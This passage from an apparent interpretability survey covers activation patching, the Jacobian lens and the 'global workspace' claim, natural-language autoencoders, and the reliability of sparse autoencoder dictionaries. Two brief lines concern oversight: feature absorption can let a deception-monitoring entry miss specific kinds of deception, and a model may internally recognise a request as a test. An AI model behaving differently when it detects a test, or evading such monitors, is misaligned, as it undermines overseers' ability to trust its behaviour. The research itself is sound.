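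The purely additive account could still hold if "cats as subject" and "cats as object" had separate vectors. McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the model would need a vector for every such combination, and their equation also worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it. This comparison is a better test of the hypothesis than another accurate probe, because the two accounts predict different things.

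### When patching a direction misleads

Subspace patching replaces an activation's value along one direction with its value from another input and leaves everything else alone. For a direction v of length one,

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) showed that the behaviour can change as predicted even when the model does not use this direction. A tiny network illustrates why. Its three neurons have activations (x, 0, x) for an input x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is therefore x, and only the third neuron contributes to it.

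Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred x. But the third neuron, which normally carries x to the output, has not changed. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second neuron, which does but had been inactive.

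Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They argue that the effect has many opportunities to arise in MLP neurons because a block with 4d neurons writes a vector with only d entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in neuron space don't change its output. They also propose that some fact edits work this way, which would help explain why a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact.

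Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find natural and desirable. For example, a direction spread over many neurons will usually include some part that the next step ignores. They attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

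The reply weakens the case for calling every such direction an illusion, but the calculation for the three-neuron network is still correct. In that network, patching one neuron at a time separates the two explanations. Patching only the second neuron does nothing, because it is zero for both inputs, while patching only the third transfers x correctly. Researchers who have optimised a direction to change behaviour therefore need separate evidence that the model uses it on ordinary inputs.

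### The Jacobian lens

All these methods require researchers to choose a concept first. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its concepts from the model's vocabulary. Anthropic announced it on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The full study is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

The method begins with a small change to the residual stream at a middle layer. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each entry of the final vector changes for each small change in an entry of the middle one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 text excerpts:

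J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

J-lens = Norm(Jh) W

Norm and W mean the same as in the logit lens. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. If a push along one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in one text and lowers it by 2 in another, the average effect is zero, while a push that raises it by 0.5 in both texts has an average effect of 0.5. The lens also gives each token a direction, v = Jᵀu, where u is the token's column in W. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, a small push along this direction raises the token's score most steeply on average.

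Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens shows more of the intermediate steps than the tuned lens, which tends to show the final answer instead. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

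The J-space contains every vector that is a positively weighted sum of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. It works like an SAE dictionary whose entries are fixed in advance by the vocabulary. The part of an activation inside the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

### How much of the "global workspace" comes from the lens?

In global workspace theory, most processes in the brain run separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in language models: a model can report its contents, hold them in mind on instruction, use them in reasoning and pass them to many different computations, while routine processing goes on without the J-space. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

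Some of this follows from the way they built the lens, and they say that a link between its readings and the model's reports is to be expected. To test whether the J-space has a special role, they computed concept directions from differences of means, without using the lens. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| What they swapped | New item among the top five when naming a choice | New answer ranked first in two-step questions |
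|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contains about 93% of the variance in the first experiment and 85–90% in the second. The middle column is still less surprising than it looks, because the lens picks out the directions that most increase the model's tendency to produce particular words. Removing them should leave a remainder that does little to make the model name "rugby" instead of "soccer". The last column is stronger evidence, because the lens defines the "China" direction by its effect on the word "China", and that definition doesn't require a swap from France to China to change the capital as well.

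Even this could have a simpler explanation, because the direction for a country might already contain part of the direction for its capital. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model, as expected if the model uses that concept to work out the answer.

Their evidence for "broadcast" also comes partly from how the directions were chosen. They found that MLP blocks amplify token directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that each token direction is a mixture of the averaged network's response channels, with more weight on the stronger ones. Later layers are likely to amplify directions chosen for their effect on the output.

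The distinction between flexible and automatic processing could also be circular. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for the word "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This shows that the "Spanish" direction is not what keeps the text in Spanish. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

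The vocabulary also limits what the lens can show. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", because these are the words' first tokens. The lens lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them, a problem McCoy and colleagues also raise for sums of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also say that a model's workspace may include more than words, but the lens can't show whether it does because it returns only words.

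Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, gives an example from Qwen 3.6 27B. The model's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" and "this sentence". These tokens appeared in lens readings for ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that could be prose, and steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns and poems. With an English vocabulary that lacked such tokens, the lens could not have revealed this, even if the model represented the same thing.

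Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it, but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the two. They wrote their commentary in discussion with one of the study's researchers, while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The evidence for reusable intermediate results is good, but the larger claim that these results form one workspace organised around words depends much more on the tool.

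### Revised lenses and replications on open models

Gurnee and colleagues found almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, and placed the start of the workspace after those layers. They acknowledged that the lens might be failing there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) tests this by changing how the gradients are calculated, without changing how the model runs. It treats some quantities as constants, such as the scaling factor in normalisation steps, so that fewer errors build up as the gradients pass back through the layers.

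In a prompt about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranked it in the top thousand. Ablating R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than ablating J-lens directions on nearly all the open models tested. However, the R-lens had no readability advantage on the smallest models.

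In these models, the early layers therefore looked empty at least partly because of the tool. The workspace may still start later than layer 2, because "Japan" could be a simple association with "sushi". Gurnee and colleagues also found one piece of evidence for a boundary without using the lens. They gave the model mixtures of two country names and measured where the activation fell between the two pure cases. As the mixture changed, the activation moved smoothly in early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the model it jumped from one country to the other.

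Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026, *Circuits Updates*) presented the J++ lens, which adds two changes to the R-lens method. It groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readings. It also filters out irrelevant tokens that keep appearing. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. It still applies one linear map per layer and reads the result as vocabulary tokens, so it keeps the J-lens's main assumptions. Discarding poor readings makes the output look cleaner by design, so tests with known intermediate steps are more informative than the output's appearance.

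Nanda and two colleagues had mixed results when they tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the findings on misspelled words and on English concepts in other languages, and had moderate success with instructions to hold a concept in mind. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of errors or because the model was weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were linearly related. The simpler explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude could therefore still hold for Qwen on these questions.

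*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Its author, a self-described beginner, checked the gradients numerically and refitted the lens on more text. But the main test measured how well each lens recovered the next token, while the J-lens is meant to show intermediate concepts. The J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is a more relevant failure. GPT-2 is unusually well suited to the logit lens, so the result may not extend to newer models.

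Other work examines what the average contains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the signal comes from short distances and a few positions, and proposes discarding the rest as noise. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, had an AI agent run experiments on six models with little supervision. At most a quarter of a push's immediate effect on the output reached the next token. The effect kept shrinking with distance, and it faded more slowly in the early layers than in the supposed workspace. If the workspace stored concepts, the effect might be expected to last longer there, although attention can also retrieve a concept again when it is needed. Elie also found that the measurements change with the text used for the average, so a lens describes a model together with that text.

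### Descriptions of a whole activation in prose

Some newer tools avoid both single directions and single tokens. They take a whole activation vector and return a description in ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three designs. The first inserts the vector into a prompt and lets the model itself explain it. The second trains a model to answer questions about activations. The third is the natural-language autoencoder, which Anthropic released in May 2026. One model turns the activation h into a text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

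h → text → ĥ

As in an SAE, training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the activation h, but a passage of prose replaces the list of active dictionary features. Prose can state relations that can only be suggested by a list of tokens, for example that the model has recognised a request as a test.

The describing model is itself a language model, so it can write a plausible sentence that has no basis in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues note this risk and the method's greater need for compute. Good reconstruction only partly guards against false descriptions, because a text may contain enough correct information to rebuild most of the vector and still include a false detail. Researchers also can't ablate a sentence as they would a direction. To test a sentence, they have to turn it back into a change in the activations. For instance, they can edit the text, rebuild the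 vector and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the edit.

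## How much of what a sparse dictionary shows comes from the dictionary?

Unlike probes and the J-lens, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But the researcher chooses the number of entries in the dictionary, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the method of labelling, and each choice affects the finished dictionary.

### The case for dictionary features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and examined a 4,096-entry dictionary most closely.

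One entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this entry. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers subtracted the entry's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from different random weights, contained an entry whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the first entry's. The effect on predictions is especially good evidence that the entry is not just a product of the dictionary, because an SAE learns only from activations and gets no information about how the model uses them.

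The team chose such examples because they were easy to analyse. To judge typical cases, one author scored 162 dictionary features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scorer saw examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest, and gave a separate score to each of 412 activation intervals. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a dictionary feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. A test with automated labels also favoured dictionary features. Anthropic's model Claude wrote labels for features and neurons, then used them to predict which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for dictionary features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

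In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. One entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Another responds to programming errors, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers set this entry's activation to three times its usual maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they made the activation strongly negative, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

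Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen dictionary features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a label for each and used it to predict activations on new text, with significantly better predictions for the dictionary features. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, so the dictionary had not simply rediscovered the neurons.

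These experiments are good evidence that activations contain directions with specific meanings and predictable effects, and that many of these directions don't line up with single neurons. They don't establish that a dictionary lists the parts a model is made of. Bricken and colleagues took no position on that, but they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features". Such a set would have to be complete, contain no entry that can be broken down further, and come out the same each time a dictionary is trained. Later researchers have tested these requirements.

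### How complete is the reconstruction?

A list of active entries describes only the part of an activation that the SAE manages to rebuild. The remainder is the reconstruction error. Researchers commonly report it through one of two scores:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so any description based on them missed up to about a third of it. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 4,096 entries recovered 79% of the loss, and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%.

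Replacing a layer's activations with zeros does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction compares well, so a score such as 94.5% can look nearly complete on a linear scale from 0 to 100%. Suppose L is 3 and L₀ is 8. A dictionary that raises the loss to 3.25 scores 95%, and one that raises it to 3.05 scores 99%. The two points almost touch on a linear plot, although the first dictionary adds five times as much loss. A logarithmic plot of the shortfall from 100% would separate them clearly.

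The last few per cent of the loss are also the hardest to recover. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further gain takes more and more entries, and they warn that the fraction of loss recovered may mislead readers for this reason. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for eight GPT-2 dictionaries that fit this expectation. Going from 768 to 98,304 entries raised the loss recovered from 91.5% to 98.0%, but the largest dictionary still had 42% of the smallest one's squared error. The same 768-entry dictionary scores 87.6% instead of 91.5% when it is compared with average activations rather than zeros.

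Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a more demanding comparison in 2024. They replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, several narrower entries often replace one broad entry. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three, and a 16,384-entry dictionary had many more. The number of entries for a topic therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, so researchers can't treat it as the number of concepts the model has.

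In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They found that one dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B had separate entries for words beginning with a capital "L" and words beginning with a small "l". This split is fairly harmless, because anyone looking for words beginning with L can find both entries and use them together.

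They also found a more serious problem in another dictionary for the same model. Entry 6510 appears to detect words that start with S and is active on most of them, but not on "short". Entry 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, is active instead. Its direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as that of entry 6510. But entry 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as entry 6510 is on other S words, so the two contribute similar amounts of "starts with S".

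To check that the model used the "starts with S" component of entry 1085, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the right first letter over the others. Ablating entry 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other entry. After they removed that component from the entry, ablating the entry had no significant effect. The model does represent that "short" starts with S, but a researcher who watched only entry 6510 would conclude that it doesn't. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific entry (1085) has absorbed part of the general one (6510).

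An SAE can fold a general feature into a more specific one because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate entries reconstruct their sum with a penalty of 2λ. A single entry of length one that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use the combined entry for that word and switch off the general "starts with S" entry without making the reconstruction less accurate.

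Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's entry stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. The team found this absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not remove it. The problem matters most for anyone using an entry to monitor for something such as deception, because the entry may not respond to specific kinds of deception that have their own entries.

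### Small dictionaries are incomplete, large ones are not atomic

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units: a set that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. They compared entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, the procedure was as follows:

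1. For each entry in the larger dictionary, find the most similar entry in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, add the entry to the smaller dictionary. The reconstruction usually improves, which means that the smaller dictionary lacked this information.
3. If the similarity is above 0.7, adding the entry usually makes the reconstruction worse, because the stitched dictionary now represents the same information twice. Swap the entry, along with any others like it, for its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

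A dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest entries in a dictionary with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the phrase was present, the smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, and the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Altogether, 657 of the 1,536 entries had no close match in the smaller dictionary. The smaller dictionary had therefore left things out, so splitting alone can't explain the difference between the two.

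The larger dictionaries had a different fault. Some of their entries each resembled several entries in a smaller dictionary, as if combining them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six entries, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine entries can give each combination its own entry, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-entry dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

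The researchers tested whether real entries break down in this way by training a second SAE on the directions of the first one's 49,152 entries, instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and described each original direction with about four of them. It broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

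The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence than the stitching results. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts listed for Einstein may leave out nearly half of that entry's direction. It also has its own sparsity constraint, so its parts are no more certain to be atomic than the entries it was meant to break down. And a model could use a single unit for Einstein whose direction happens to lie close to those of related concepts. Still, the experiment shows that a large dictionary's entries have a regular internal structure, which researchers miss if they treat each entry as indivisible.

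### The same data with a different random seed

If a dictionary listed a model's own parts, training it again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on activations from Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired entries across the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, and counted an entry as shared if it and its partner had a similarity of at least 0.7 both in what switches them on and in the direction they write.

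The first two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their entries. SAEs with 131,072 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the entries in a typical one of the nine still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

SAE dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the most active entries. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found agreement above 90%. Longer training increased agreement, but adding entries reduced it, which is evidence against the conjecture that ever larger dictionaries approach one true set, at least for the sizes and designs tested.

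Some of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would not have known that the country-name entry was missing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, likewise concludes in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

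### Networks with random weights

A network that has never learned anything should contain no learned concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this as a test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token vectors, and others randomised those too. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared, which removes any link between a word and its representation.

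A language model wrote labels for 100 entries from each SAE. It then used each label to predict whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that had activated the entry. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and the control scored near chance.

A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find an entry for that word, and the label "the word *nature*" will predict its activity well. An entry can therefore be monosemantic without reflecting anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In the random networks, most entries responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks the entries in later layers responded to a wider range.

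Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many single-token features, but could not make sense of most of the others. The two results are compatible because Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random networks in small models, and because Bricken and colleagues examined the features directly, while Heap and colleagues compared average scores. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but they stress that they aren't claiming SAEs find nothing more.

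### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness into the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known concept directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts active at a time. Each SAE also had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Three other recent designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts.

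In a more realistic version, some concepts were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly always the most common ones. None of the SAEs found the rare concepts, which are often the reason for training a large dictionary.

The researchers then compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed random, using real activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table shows explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs. It also shows how BatchTopK SAEs did on a test of whether changing dictionary entries can edit one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

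| Version of the SAE | What stays random | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | All directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | What each entry responds to, apart from its threshold | 0.60 | 0.63 |

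Automated label scores were also close, at 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. On a test of how well single entries pick out a known concept, the restricted versions scored at most 0.07 lower.

The closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. Training can still give a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 can reflect a good deal of learning. Both versions with restricted directions could also learn when each entry should be active. The two fully frozen versions are the cleaner test, and they did much worse at reconstruction and somewhat worse at editing.

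Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and the study doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. With tens of thousands of dictionary entries to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance, so a researcher needs a random baseline to know how much of a good score comes from training.

### Why dictionary features tend to look monosemantic

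Three of the analyst's choices make each entry more likely to appear to have one meaning. The sparsity penalty does this most directly, because using a single dedicated entry incurs a smaller penalty than combining general ones. Training a language model can instead favor neurons that respond to several contexts. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's next token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though the network contains no superposition.

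This example also complicates the link between polysemanticity and superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train language models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic. An SAE minimises squared error instead of prediction loss, and squared error doesn't reward this kind of pooling in the same way. The SAE's entries can therefore be more specific than the units the model uses.

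A wider dictionary adds to the effect, because its average entry is active on less text and so has fewer chances to respond to unrelated things. In an SAE with 16,384 entries, of which 64 are active on each token, the average entry is active on 0.4% of tokens. In the million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active at a time, the average entry is active on less than 0.03%. One of the larger dictionaries for the one-layer model has over a hundred entries that respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. Each may look monosemantic, but the size of the dictionary helped determine how finely the SAE divided that word.

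Automated labels can then hide the meanings that remain. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an entry that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. If its label mentions only Socrates and is tested on a random sample of text, the sample will probably contain neither Socrates nor Los Angeles. The label then gets a perfect score for predicting that the entry is never active, even though it omits Los Angeles.

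Other scoring methods include passages that activate the entry, but test only whether it is active, not how strongly. Zhang and Wang instead show a language model the label and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to put them in order. They checked this method on 80 artificial features by comparing the scores of a correct label and one that swapped the medium and high cases. The correct label scored higher for all 80 features with their method, but for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring.

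They applied the method to more than 600 SAEs and sorted each dictionary's entries by dominance, an entry's average share of the total activation. The language model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This small gap appeared in 65% of the SAEs and was not statistically significant for two of the seven designs. Ideally, the dominant entries would score higher than the rest, because they make up most of what a researcher sees when describing an activation.

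The dominant entries also had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicate directions. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one entry responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They are rarely active together, but they write similar directions, and adding either one to the model's activations had almost the same effect on its output. A viewer shows them as two features with clear and different meanings, although their effects suggest that they are a single feature.

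A label can also describe every passage that activates an entry but fit other passages that don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model examples that activated an entry, asked it to write similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the entry. Of 1,347 entries with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that did not activate an entry as indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for further real examples.

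Most entries did well on this test, but the researchers had to exclude many rare ones and many that depended on a longer context. These exclusions may have favoured simple entries. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider. Absorption would lower sensitivity, though the test doesn't identify the cause.

### Useful units need not be unique

A dictionary can be useful even if another would have worked equally well. The Arabic entry affects the model's predictions even if a second SAE would divide Arabic text differently. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Researchers who take this view give up on a complete inventory but can keep individual findings that have causal support.

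Another defence is that the disagreement between dictionaries may be less important than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most entries reappeared either almost every time or almost never, and the first group was larger. The 75% figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that entries write.

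Removing stable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to compensate for their being active less often. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable entries and 11% of those for stable ones. The researchers also combined stable entries from several SAEs into a new dictionary, which after brief further training explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Training several times and keeping the entries that recur is therefore a workable safeguard for anyone with the resources to do it.

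Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable entries reflect real structure. For example, an SAE can use many different sets of directions to describe points on the circle of weekdays from the previous section. Two SAEs might learn different sets, so that no entry in one matches any entry in the other, although both describe the same plane. In a test with artificial data, SAEs recovered the right subspace in such cases but differed in the individual directions they learned.

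For GPT-2 the evidence is less clear-cut. The unstable entries span about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance. More informatively, a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well in another, which suggests that they occupy a characteristic region. But nobody can write a label for a region with hundreds of dimensions. Where only the subspace is stable, researchers can reproduce the unit but lose the readable single features they used a dictionary to find.

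## Were neurons unreadable, or were the instruments weak?

Researchers accepted the faults of learned dictionaries largely because they expected neurons to be worse. In 2026 several teams tested that expectation. The first problem was that circuit studies comparing SAE features with a baseline of "neurons" had often not measured neurons.

### What earlier circuit studies measured

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE features as the parts of a circuit. In the notation used earlier, an MLP block computes act(u W₁) W₂, where W₂ is the down projection. The neurons are the entries of act(u W₁), before the down projection. Earlier circuit studies had used the entries of the block's output, after the down projection, as their baseline.

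Suppose a single neuron is active, at strength 2, and its row of W₂ is (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Before the down projection, one number describes this activity. After it, the output is (0.6, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8), and a circuit made of output entries must include all four. In a real model the row has thousands of entries. The output also has no privileged basis, which Arora and colleagues suggest is why it performs poorly.

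They tested both on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The test has four sentence templates, and in the harder ones other words separate the subject from its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, the researchers chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. The measure m is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

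A circuit here consists of the units with the highest attribution. To test it, the researchers set every other unit to its average activation over the dataset, and then did the opposite, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest alone:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

m(circuit) is measured with only the circuit working normally, m(rest) with everything except the circuit, and m(none) with nothing. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. If the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one and the averaged-out model scores them equally, a circuit that produces a 3.6-point gap on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the gap is still 1.2 points without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.3, so it is missing units that can do part of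 the job.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons, but the rest of the gap came from how researchers had chosen the units.

### A better estimate of what each neuron contributes

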